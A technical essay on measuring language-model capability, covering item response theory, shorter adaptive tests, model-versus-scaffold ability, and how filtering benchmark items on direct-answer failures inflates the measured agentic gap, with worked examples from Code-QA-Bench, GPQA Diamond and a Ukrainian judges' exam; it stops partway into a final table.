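Suppose all the items in test A have one difficulty and all those in test B have another. Model X takes both tests and scores 50% on A and 27% on B. Under the Rasch model, B is one unit harder than A. Model Y takes only B and scores 50%, so it is one unit more able than X, and we would expect it to score 73% on A without having taken it. In practice, an analyst wants many models that have taken both tests, because if X were the only one, an error in its scores would shift every comparison between the tests.

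Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. To make sure that the benchmarks overlapped, they left out models with scores on three or fewer. Their formula resembles the two-parameter model, but it predicts an average score instead of the chance of passing one item:

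score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is lower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. The scale is fixed by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, is 2.65. This 1.05-unit difference implies a gain of about 10 percentage points on WinoGrande, from 83% to 93%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it would imply a gain of about 26 percentage points, from 40% to 66%.

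Item response theory can compare models from years apart, even when the older model would score near zero on current tests and the newer one near 100% on the old tests. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. Their capability estimates predicted METR's time horizons better than GPQA Diamond scores did.

Whole-benchmark scores have some drawbacks compared with scores on individual items. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the questions were the same. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and worse than predicted on a test with images, so a single capability number misses some differences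 between developers.

### How the filtered tests fared

Evaluators can use IRT to check whether filtering produced useful tests. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) fitted the three-parameter model to 29 language datasets at once. They trained 18 models, including some deliberately weak ones, and saved each at five stages of training, which gave them 90 sets of answers. For each item, they measured the slope of P against θ at the best model's ability. A steep slope means a slightly stronger model would have a noticeably better chance of answering correctly, so the item has headroom.

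HellaSwag's builders used adversarial filtering, replacing wrong answers that a model could easily spot. The dataset was among the three with the most headroom. RoBERTa scored 84.1% on it, compared with 95.6% for people. The original, unfiltered SNLI was among the most saturated. This is good evidence that adversarial filtering can produce a test that separates strong models.

The other filtered sets had more mixed results. Most items in WinoGrande and in ARC's Challenge Set were hard, and RoBERTa scored 37.5% on the Challenge Set, compared with 62.5% on the Easy Set. But neither was among the three datasets with the most headroom, and WinoGrande was difficult for all the models. Vania and colleagues conclude that a dataset with many hard items doesn't always have items that separate strong models from weak ones. A filter based only on whether models fail can't distinguish hard items that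 separate models from hard items that don't.

The advantage of the filtered sets didn't last either. When Zhou and colleagues analyzed 11 benchmarks with 12 newer models, the Challenge Set had the lowest average difficulty and HellaSwag the second lowest. The hardest items overall rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. IRT can measure this problem but not fix it, because keeping and calibrating old items doesn't produce new hard ones.

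IRT also doesn't answer the main argument for filtering, that a model may pass an item by a shortcut. If models can guess an answer from a clue in the wording, IRT will usually give that item a low difficulty. Vania and colleagues found the ARCT dataset moderately difficult, even though other researchers had already found clues of this kind in it. They say they didn't check whether any of the datasets they studied tests the skill it is supposed to test. To learn whether a question needs the repository, an evaluator still has to test models without it.

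### Shorter tests

IRT, like filtering, can save money by shortening a test. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) showed that 100 carefully chosen questions from MMLU's total of about 14,000 are enough to estimate a model's score accurately. Unlike a filtered set, these 100 are meant to reproduce the score on the full test, including its easy questions.

Adaptive testing chooses different items for each model. The evaluator starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the item that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. Weaker models soon get easier items and stronger models get harder ones, but their ability estimates are still comparable because all the items are on one scale. This requires items that cover a wide range of difficulty, which a filtered set doesn't have.

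*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applies adaptive testing to models during training, describes a limit of this method. If a new model is better than every model used for calibration, the procedure soon moves to items that none of those models could answer. The calibration data doesn't show which of these items are harder, so the calibration needs regular updates with newer models.

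Zhou and colleagues tested how well different ways of choosing items reproduce a ranking of models based on human preferences. With weak models excluded, all 41,871 items together gave a Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.24. The 1,000 most informative items gave 0.90. If the ranking covered seven models, which would fit these figures, the full collection put 13 of the 21 possible pairs in the same order as people did, and the selected items put 20 in that order. With weak models included, selecting items raised τ only from 0.64 to 0.69.

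Choosing items by discrimination alone didn't work for the strong models. They all scored the same on the 1,000 most discriminating items, which suggests that these items mainly separated strong models from weak ones. An item is useful only if it discriminates at the ability level of the models being compared. The result for choosing items by information is encouraging, but it comes from only seven models, and Zhou and colleagues had used the same models to estimate the item properties. It would be more convincing if the 1,000 items chosen by information also ranked new models well.

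### Separating the model from the scaffold

Ordinary IRT gives each combination of AI model and scaffold a single ability. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split this ability in two:

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − b)

Here θₘ is the AI model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's ability, and b is the task's difficulty. They fitted this formula to public results from four coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents must fix reported problems in real software. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 they must work on a computer's command line, and in GSO they must make programs faster.

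The separation relies on models and scaffolds appearing in different combinations. If several AI models do better with one scaffold than with another on tasks of equal difficulty, the formula attributes the difference to the scaffold. Separating the two also links the benchmarks, because individual models and scaffolds often appear on more than one leaderboard, though the same agent rarely does.

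On the resulting scale, the average task has a difficulty of −0.87 in SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 in SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 in GSO. An agent with a total ability of 0 would have about a 70%, 40% and 5% chance of solving tasks of these difficulties. If a better scaffold raised its ability by 1.5, its chances would rise by about 21, 35 and 14 percentage points, so the same improvement would look more than twice as large on SWE-bench Pro as on GSO.

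Ge and colleagues tested the method by predicting the results of agents they had left out, whose AI model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Benchmark | Task's average success rate | Model plus scaffold | Standard IRT fitted to all results |
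|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The predictions come close to those of an IRT model that already had access to the answers. In another check, the AI models' abilities were estimated using only results from one scaffold, Terminus 2. These estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with those obtained by separating the effects of models and scaffolds in all the Terminal-Bench results.

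This is good evidence that the method recovers the abilities of AI models, but weaker evidence that the two abilities combine by addition. Ge and colleagues tried other formulas on SWE-bench Verified. Using only the larger of the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.937, against 0.939 for the sum. Letting some models benefit more than others from a good scaffold also gave 0.939. On Terminal-Bench, each AI model appeared with only about three scaffolds on average, which leaves little data for detecting such differences.

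The estimates for individual scaffolds are less reliable. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the agent's success comes from the scaffold rather than the model. Ge and colleagues note that these scaffolds tend to get high estimates when the one model they are paired with is strong. They also warn that model and scaffold abilities may stop being additive as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds.

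Their method can also reduce testing. For 30 agents left out of the original fit, they predicted ability from the AI model and scaffold, then refined the prediction with adaptive testing. Before an agent had attempted any tasks, the prediction was off by 0.79 on average. Choosing tasks at random, without this starting prediction, took about 10 tasks to do as well. After about 40 tasks, the choice of method made little difference. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so stopping at 40 tasks could still be worthwhile.

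They also tried to predict the difficulty of new tasks from the problem statement, the code, the tests and the reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised AUC from 0.718 to 0.841. Krsteski and Meyer object that AUC can be high even if the difficulty estimates are useless, because strong agents succeed more often anyway. In their data from 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. When they measured how well predictions ranked the tasks within a benchmark, the correlation was 0.40 if they had trained on other tasks from that benchmark and 0.23 if they hadn't. For now, running models on the tasks is a much better way to calibrate them.

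Ge and colleagues didn't compare agents with direct answering, but an analyst could treat direct answering as one more scaffold. The agentic gap would then be the ability of the agent's scaffold minus that of direct answering. If the abilities simply add, this difference has to be the same for every AI model. That doesn't seem to fit SWE-QA-Pro, where tools helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lot and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct not at all, although their direct-answering scores were only 3.4 points apart. It would be better to give each AI model its own gap, δₘ:

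P = σ(θₘ + δₘx − b)

Here θₘ is the model's ability when it answers directly, and x is 0 for direct answering and 1 for the agentic condition. This is the same as treating the two conditions as separate test-takers, as in the worked example, where δₘ was 1.5. The formula applies to answers marked right or wrong, so SWE-QA-Pro's graded marks would need another version of IRT, such as the partial credit model.

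## The case for keeping every question and varying what the model can use

Filtering changes which questions a score covers, and item response theory changes the scale of the score. Evaluators can instead keep every question and the original scale. They choose questions from a defined population of tasks, give every question to the model under each condition, and report the average mark for each condition and the differences between these averages.

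Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its coding assistant read its repositories. It wants to know how much access would improve the assistant's answers to its developers' questions, on average. The assistant can already answer some of those questions without the code, so access would barely improve those answers. Those questions still belong in the average, because developers will keep asking them.

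### Sampling from a defined population

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. Under that assumption, the average score estimates the average over the whole collection. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, and the evaluator doesn't need to model difficulty. NIST agrees that a simple average gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. A statistical model of difficulty can narrow the intervals, but it needs more assumptions.

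Few test builders sample this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items and 7.0% used only random sampling. It gives the example of a test that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers.

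Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix this. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends sampling tasks by a written rule if the goal is to extrapolate to professional work. The company, for example, might take every tenth question its developers asked last quarter.

The wording of each question is also a sample from many possible wordings, and evaluations usually include only one. Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models about 20 versions of each question in eight language tasks. In a task about causation, a smaller Qwen model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the original wording, but the larger model had a higher average score across the new versions.

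### Comparing conditions on the same items

If a model scores higher as an agent on one set of questions than it does answering a different set directly, the agent's set may just have been easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to one student scoring 50% on this year's exam and another scoring 60% on last year's. The same 10-point difference would be stronger evidence that the second student is better if both had taken the same exam.

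The statistics show how much stronger. If a is the mark as an agent and d is the mark for a direct answer to the same item, the standard error of the average gap over N items is:

SE = √[ (Var(a) + Var(d) − 2 Cov(a, d)) / N ]

The covariance, Cov(a, d), is positive when items that are hard in one condition also tend to be hard in the other. Using different items for the two conditions removes this covariance from the variance of the gap. If the two sets of marks have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, using the same items halves the variance of the gap. The benefit is smaller if the agent does well on nearly every item, because its marks then hardly depend on which items were hard for direct answering.

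Repeating each question also helps, since models don't give the same answer every time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Running both conditions also lets evaluators account for unwanted knowledge without deleting questions. Bean and colleagues recommend that if a test depends on background knowledge it isn't meant to measure, evaluators should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. For a test of reading code, direct answering provides that separate test.

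### How Code-QA-Bench works

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to ten well-known Python projects, including Django and scikit-learn. They wanted to measure memorization, whereas SWE-QA-Pro uses little-known repositories to limit it.

The answers were written before the questions. A program split each project's documentation into chunks and picked the most detailed ones as topics. For each topic, Claude Opus 4.6 explored the code with tools for reading files, listing folders and searching, then wrote a reference answer citing at least three facts from the code. A model checked the answer against the documentation, and another check removed any claim that a reader couldn't recover from the code alone. Claude then wrote a short question to fit the answer, with a list of key points for the judge. One question is how pytest, a testing tool, handles errors during clean-up. The answer is that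 it runs every clean-up function, starting with the most recently added, even if some fail, and bundles the errors together.

This produced 528 "code-derivable" tasks. Another 100 tasks are "documentation-dependent", and Claude wrote their reference answers from the documentation in one turn, without looking at the code.

Every task has three conditions. Closed-book is direct answering. In the code-only condition it works as an agent for up to 60 turns, in a copy of the repository with all comments and documentation removed. In the documented condition it gets the full repository. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and the scores run from 0 to 1:

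| Tasks and model | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-derivable, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.331 |
| Code-derivable, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.450 |
| Code-derivable, Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.359 |
| Code-derivable, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.290 |
| Code-derivable, mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.357 |
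| Documentation-dependent, mean | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.231 |

The gain from code was 0.357 on the 528 main tasks, about one and a half times the 0.23 reported in the abstract, which comes from the 100 documentation-dependent tasks. Documentation added another 0.071 on the tasks written to need it and almost nothing on the others. Gemini did slightly worse with documentation on the code-derivable tasks, perhaps because it used turns reading files that didn't help.

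Claude and DeepSeek have nearly the same code-only score, but DeepSeek gains much more from the code because it did worse without it. A large gain can therefore mean that a model knows little about the project, so the gain alone doesn't measure skill as an agent. Reporting the score in every condition makes this easy to see.

### How far to trust the gain

Sampling error is a minor concern. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of about 0.013 on Claude's gain of 0.331, even without accounting for the use of the same tasks in both conditions. That margin treats the 528 tasks as independent, although they come from only ten repositories. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, but even a margin three times as large would leave no doubt that code access helped.

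It is much less clear which population the tasks represent. Zhang and colleagues told Claude that its answers must contain facts that can "ONLY be known by reading the actual source code". This instruction selects for questions that are hard to answer directly, even though they didn't filter out easy questions afterward. The documentation-dependent tasks, which Claude wrote without this instruction, have a higher closed-book score and a smaller gain. So 0.357 is probably too high an estimate of the gain for the everyday questions that developers ask about these ten projects. For a company's private code, which models can't have memorized, the gain might be larger.

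*RepoProbe* (2026) may come closer to a real population, because its reference answers are ones that developers accepted. Running its questions under the three conditions would be a useful check.

The marking is another weak point. Only one judge marked the answers, and nobody compared its marks with a person's. When a model checked the reference answers against the documentation, it gave 61.6% of them a warning for minor discrepancies, and all of those answers stayed in the evaluation.

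Claude is also one of the four models tested. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that generalizing from a benchmark requires, among other things, data that are independent of the models, and here they aren't. The effect on the ranking seems small, since DeepSeek matched Claude in the code-only condition. But all four agents had the same tools as the agent that wrote the answers, so they were likely to find the same files and mention the same facts. A direct answer that was correct but made different points would lose marks for completeness, which could inflate the gain for every model.

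The mark for specificity could also inflate the gain, but leaving it out on the documentation-dependent tasks gives almost exactly the same gain, 0.234. Direct answers to these tasks averaged 3.74 out of 5 for specificity, presumably because models remember function names from such famous projects. Specificity might matter more on the 528 code-derivable tasks, but those have no separate marks.

Three of the four models scored above 0.87 with the code, so the ceiling limits what the test can measure. Claude could have gained at most 0.440 over its closed-book score, and DeepSeek at most 0.558. Better agents would soon all score nearly the same with the code, so the differences between their gains would mostly reflect what they knew beforehand.

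Zhang and colleagues say the near-zero effect of documentation on the code-derivable tasks validates their design. They concede that this result is partly self-confirming, because they had removed every claim that needed documentation, but reply that the design also predicted a benefit on the other 100 tasks, and that this benefit might not have appeared. It was fairly likely to appear, though, because Claude had written the reference answers for those tasks from the documentation.

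The gain from code also reflects several changes at once, because the agent gets the code, the tools and many more turns together. Evaluators could add a condition that puts the relevant files in the prompt and allows only one turn to answer. This would help separate the ability to understand the code from the ability to find it.

### Average accuracy and ability

An average over a population and an IRT ability measure slightly different things. Jo and Wilson argue that each comes with its own theory of capability. When evaluators report average accuracy, capability means the expected score on a set of questions, whereas in IRT it means the hidden quantity that best explains which questions the model got right, given their difficulty and discrimination.

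Two models with equal accuracy can therefore have different abilities. Suppose a test has ten items of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. Model X passes four of the high-discrimination items and one of the others, and model Y does the reverse. Both score 50%, but the two-parameter model gives X an ability of about 0.45 and Y about −0.45 because it gives more weight to items that separate test-takers sharply. An evaluator who wants to know how many questions a model will answer correctly should treat the two models as equal.

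In the experiment with seven small models, the two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order. The choice of method mattered more when comparing tasks. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether any of five words belongs to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm. Jo and Wilson attribute the difference to the category questions being harder. Their difficulty depends on how the other six models did, so the ability estimate may largely reflect how the Qwen model compares with those models.

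They found a bigger change with two methods that estimate separate skills. One attributed the models' poor results on a film-recommendation task to weak social reasoning. The other also accounted for a lack of world knowledge and produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about that skill from the same answers.

Jo and Wilson don't think any of these theories is strictly better. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what structure they assume the tasks have and which sources of variation they allow for. Evaluators would then check whether another plausible theory would change the result. For an agentic gap, they would state whether the gap is a difference in expected marks or in ability.

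### Objections from the other two approaches

Supporters of filtering can object that many items in an unfiltered test measure recall. On the tasks whose answers can be derived from the code, models answering directly earned 58% as many marks as agents with the code.

Subtracting the direct-answering score removes much but not all of the effect of recall. A model that remembers how Django is organized may know which file to open even when it can't answer the question directly. Its memory then raises its agentic score but not its direct-answering score, which widens the gap. Filtering has the same problem, because the filter would keep this question. Choosing unfamiliar repositories, as SWE-QA-Pro does, is a better remedy.

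Keeping every item is a reversible choice. If the builders publish the marks for each item in each condition, anyone can delete the items that models answered directly and see how the results change, but nobody can recover the full results from a filtered test. The drawback is that the test requires many answers, and the judge has to mark each one. Code-QA-Bench needed 7,536 answers for four models.

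People who use IRT object instead that an average still depends on the mix of items. *Module 16 Comparison of CTT and IRT* (2025), a teaching text on educational testing, explains that test-dependent scores are of no value for comparing people who took tests of very different difficulty. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a related "benchmark lottery", in which small changes in the choice of tasks can change the ranking of methods.

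The objection applies to Code-QA-Bench. A test with equal numbers of its two kinds of task would show a gain from code of 0.294, compared with 0.357 for the code-derivable tasks alone. The gain was also smaller for "why" questions (0.301) than for "what", "where" and "how" questions (0.369 to 0.384). Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of all four types, though developers don't ask them equally often. If half of all questions were "why" questions, the overall gain would fall to about 0.339.

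The average gain depends on which questions are included. This is a serious problem when the questions are whatever the builder chose to write, but less serious when they come from a defined population, because the average is then meant to reflect that population. The company can reweight the results by question type to match what its own developers ask. It can't assume the gain would be the same on a population of harder questions, and it needs some model of difficulty to estimate that.

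Wang argues that randomness in models' answers weakens both IRT and filtering, because a few noisy answers can't reliably show which items caused a result. Averaging over many items is less sensitive to this noise, since it doesn't require an accurate estimate for any single item.

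## How selecting on direct-answer failures changes the agentic gap

A benchmark builder may remove the items that a model answered correctly without tools before an evaluator compares that model's agentic and direct scores on the rest. If each item is scored as pass or fail, the evaluator can calculate exactly how much the filtering widens the gap between the two scores.

### The gap before and after filtering

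Suppose a model attempts every item in the candidate pool twice, once directly and once as an agent. It may pass an item both times, only directly, only as an agent, or neither time. Items that it passes both times add the same amount to both scores, so they cancel out:

gap in the pool = P(agent only) − P(direct only)

The builder now deletes every item that the direct run passed. This leaves the agent-only items and the items that the model failed both times, which together make up 1 − P(direct) of the pool. If the evaluator reuses the same direct run for scoring, the direct score on these items has to be zero, and the gap is simply the agent's score:

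gap on the retained set = P(agent only) / (1 − P(direct))

If the agent passes every item that the direct run passes, then P(direct only) is zero and filtering multiplies the gap by 1/(1 − P(direct)). The gap grows by a quarter if the model passes 20% of the pool directly, doubles if it passes 50%, and becomes five times as large if it passes 80%.

Here is an example with 100 items, including a few that the model passes only when it answers directly:

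| | Candidate pool | Retained set |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both times | 35 | 0 |
| Passed only directly | 5 | 0 |
| Passed only as an agent | 30 | 30 |
| Failed both times | 30 | 30 |
| Direct score | 40% | 0% |
| Agentic score | 65% | 50% |
| Agentic gap | 25 points | 50 points |

The gap doubles although the model gave the same answers. Most of the increase comes from dividing by 60 items instead of 100, which alone would raise the gap from 25 points to about 42. The rest comes from removing the five items on which the agent did worse than the direct run.

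The agent's own score falls from 65% to 50%, because it had passed 35 of the 40 deleted items. A reader who sees only the gap might miss this drop and think that the retained set shows the agent at its best.

For graded marks, or for any other rule about which items to keep, there is a more general formula:

retained gap = pool gap + Cov(k, a − d) / r

Here k is 1 if the builder keeps an item and 0 if the builder deletes it, r is the share of items kept, and a and d are the agentic and direct marks. In the example, the covariance is 0.15 and r is 0.6, so the formula adds 25 points. The covariance is usually positive, because the filter keeps items with a low d, which makes a − d larger. It can be negative if the kept items are so hard that tools hardly help, as on the hardest items in the earlier Rasch example. With pass-or-fail marks, it can't be negative if the evaluator reuses the run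 that selected the items, because dividing P(agent only) by a number no greater than 1 can't make it smaller.

Removing easily searched questions, as Phan and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam, selects in the other direction and narrows the gap. Deleting 10 of the 30 agent-only items from the original 100 would reduce the gap from 25 points to about 17.

### Luck in the screening run

A direct score of zero on the retained set understates what the model can do, because it would pass some of those items on another try. Suppose it has an 80% chance of directly answering each item in half of the pool and a 20% chance for each item in the other half, for an average of 50%. In a single direct run, it would on average fail 20% of the easier items and 80% of the harder ones, so a fifth of the retained items would be easier ones. On a fresh direct run, it would pass 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% =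 32% of the retained set.

The rise from 0% to 32% is regression to the mean, the tendency of items chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one when tested again. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, gives a formula for its size, where ρ is the correlation between two measurements and z is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

expected z on the second measurement = ρ × z on the first

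In this example, two direct runs have a correlation of 0.36. A failed item scores one standard deviation, or 50 points, below average on the first run, so we expect it to score 0.36 × 50 = 18 points below average on the second, which again gives 32%.

Psychologists who study unconscious learning often select participants who scored no better than chance on a test of awareness, then show that these participants still beat chance on a test of performance. Shanks argues that this method has to produce such results for purely statistical reasons, because a low awareness score is partly measurement error. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose two scores had a correlation of 0.28. Performance averaged 101 for the whole group and 64 for those with awareness scores of zero or below. An evaluator who selects items with a direct score of zero and then finds that the agent does better on them faces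 much the same problem.

To see the effect on the gap, suppose the agent passes 90% of the easier items and 60% of the harder ones:

| Items and direct run | Direct (%) | Agentic (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Retained set, fresh direct run | 32 | 66 | 34 |
| Retained set, screening run reused | 0 | 66 | 66 |

A fresh direct run removes 32 of the 41 extra points. The other 9 remain because the filter raised the share of harder items from 50% to 80%, and tools add 40 points on those items but only 10 on the easier ones. If tools had helped more with the easier items, this shift would have made the gap smaller than in the pool, whereas luck in the screening run can only widen the gap.

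Luck matters more when the model would often pass the items it failed if it tried them again. It seems to have mattered little in Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions were so hard that four of the screening models scored only 2.7% to 8.0% on the finished test.

Luck matters more on items that a model sometimes passes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three versions of GPT the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They compared the versions in pairs and called a change on a question reliable if it was statistically significant and moved the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. Then they picked one run per version at random, as if they had asked only once. Across all comparisons, 396 answers switched between right and wrong, but only 207 of these switches matched a reliable change in the same direction. A builder who deletes questions after one run per model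 relies on the same kind of evidence.

### GPQA Diamond

To make *GPQA Diamond*, GPQA's builders kept the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes. Across all the questions they collected, experts scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question on average.

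This resembles filtering on direct-answer failures, with expertise in place of tools. Applied strictly, the rule gives the original experts a score of 100% on Diamond. It gives the non-experts at most 33%, because no more than one of the three who tried each question could be right. The gap between the groups is then at least 67 points on the answers used to select the questions, compared with 31 points across the whole collection. In practice the builders also accepted questions on which one expert was right and the other had made a clear mistake, so the experts' raw score is somewhat below 100%.

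The GPQA paper estimates that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions have an objectively correct answer. The lower figure is how often experts agreed with the question writers across the whole collection, after allowing for mistakes the experts had admitted. A flawed question can pass a filter based on agreement because an expert can choose the listed answer for a bad reason.

OpenAI recruited other experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. That is far below 100% and only slightly above the 65% for the whole collection. Regression to the mean would predict a large drop, but it may not explain all of this one, because the new experts may have had less time or motivation.

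OpenAI's o1 model scored 77.3% on Diamond on a single try, and OpenAI reported that it had surpassed human experts. The comparison used new experts. o1 would have appeared well behind the original experts, who scored 100% because their answers were used to select the questions. Using new experts was the right choice, since the original experts' score mostly reflects the selection rule.

### What item response theory can and can't correct

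IRT can correct for a harder mix of items if the analyst knows each item's difficulty from other models' answers. In the example with two kinds of item, difficulties of about −1.4 and 1.4 would give a model with ability 0 direct success rates of 80% and 20%. The Rasch model then predicts a score of 32% on the retained set. A fresh direct run also gives 32%, so the estimated direct ability stays at 0.

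The correction is less accurate for the agent in that example. Its 90% success rate on the easier items implies an ability of about 0.8, while its 60% success rate on the harder items implies about 1.8. No single ability fits both rates, so the agent's estimated ability would rise as the share of harder items grew.

IRT can't fix the problem of reusing the screening run as the direct-answer baseline. A model that fails every retained item has no finite ability estimate, because lower ability always makes those failures more likely. The simplest solution is to put the results for the deleted items back into the analysis, so that the estimate uses the model's successes as well as its failures and covers the whole pool.

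Persistent errors are harder to deal with. A model may fail an item every time for a reason peculiar to that model, such as a false belief about one software library, while other models of the same ability usually pass. Suppose every item has the same difficulty, and the average model passes half of them. The filter model also passes half on average, but it has a 90% chance on half the items and a 10% chance on the rest. If only the items it fails in one run are kept, nine-tenths of them will be items it has a 10% chance of passing, and it will score 18% on a fresh run. Because the items' known difficulties are average, IRT will estimate the model's ability at −1.5 instead of 0. A model with unrelated weaknesses would still score 50% on the same items.

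The effect on the ability gap depends on whether tools correct these errors. If they do, the estimate of the model's agentic ability is about right, but the estimate of its direct-answer ability is 1.5 units too low, so the gap is 1.5 units too large. If the model still makes the errors when it works as an agent, both estimates fall and the gap changes less.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides good evidence of persistent errors. Ovcharov took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question. This condition stands in for direct answering, with the question as the missing material. Haiku tried each item eight times with the options in random order, and Ovcharov removed the items Haiku got right at least five times.

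Haiku was wrong all eight times on 29.3% of the items, although guessing would produce this on only 10%. Something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them consistently. All of these items survived the filter. On the 8,128 retained items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov later ran Haiku twice more on the retained items, and it scored 20.6%, giving the same answer both times on every item. Regression to the mean would have moved the score toward Haiku's screening average of 38.3%, but it barely changed. Repeating the direct run doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistakes.

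### Separating screening from scoring

Persistent errors are a good reason to filter with one set of models and evaluate others. If a model took no part in the filtering, its score can't rise just because its bad luck in the screening run reverses, and its own peculiar errors didn't determine which items stayed. Ovcharov did this, using Haiku to choose the items and other models to draw conclusions about the finished set.

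This works only if the models are different enough. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study the opposite kind of selection, in which a developer tests many versions of a model privately and publishes the best score. They compared versions of one small Qwen model that developers had trained further. Across individual questions, the correlation between the versions' marks was 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Some of this correlation comes from questions that are easy or hard for every model, but it also suggests that closely related models can share many errors. Depending on the test, evaluating a model closely related to the filter model may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

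If the evaluator has to test the filter model itself, the direct answers used for screening shouldn't also count toward its score. The evaluator can run direct answering again on the retained items, which usually takes much less compute than running the agent. The new run removes the effect of chance failures during screening, but the model's persistent errors and the changed mix of items still affect the gap.

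Xu and Wu separated screening from scoring when they compared three GPT versions. They needed tests on which the versions sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so they screened 11 candidates, using 30 randomly chosen questions from each and ten runs per version. They counted a question as useful if at least one version got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. For each of three subject areas, they chose the test with the highest share of useful questions, as long as that share was at least 35%.

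Omni-MATH hard, a difficult mathematics test, had the highest share, at 70%. Xu and Wu left out GPQA Diamond, which had only 27%. With 30 questions per test, that 70% was probably partly luck. But they collected new answers for the main analysis instead of reusing the screening data, so that luck couldn't affect their results.

They also selected by test rather than by question. They drew questions at random from Omni-MATH hard and the general-knowledge test, including any that were easy for all three versions, and used every question from the instruction-following test. This kept the mix of questions within each test the same. Their choice of tests still limits what the results cover, and they say their figures are estimates for "informative benchmarks, not population rates over arbitrary workloads".

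### Scoring a sample of the discarded items

To recover the gap for the whole pool, the evaluator also needs results on the discarded items. If r is the share of items retained, then:

pool gap = r × retained gap + (1 − r) × discarded gap

In the 100-item example, the direct run passed all 40 discarded items and the agent passed 35, so the gap on those items is −12.5 points. The formula gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−12.5) = 25 points, the correct gap for the pool.

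Running the agent on a random sample of the discarded items is often enough to estimate the pool gap. If the pool had 1,000 items in the same proportions, an evaluator could run the agent on 100 of the 400 discarded ones. The estimated gap on the discarded items would have a standard error of about 3 points. This would add only about 1.3 points of uncertainty to the pool gap, because the formula multiplies the gap on discarded items by 0.4.

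Both parts of the formula have to use the same kind of direct run. In the example with two kinds of item, the builder retains half of the pool. The gaps on the retained and discarded halves are 34 and 16 points with fresh runs, and 66 and −16 with the screening run. Both pairs average 25, which is the pool gap. Combining a fresh run on the retained items with the screening run on the discarded ones would give 34 and −16, and so a wrong estimate of 9 points.

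Ovcharov tested a sample of the deleted exam questions, so the formula can be applied to real data. The gap here is the score with the question minus the score with only the options. The figures for the whole exam are calculated from Ovcharov's results, with 67.8% of the questions retained:

| Model | Retained questions | Deleted questions | Whole exam (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
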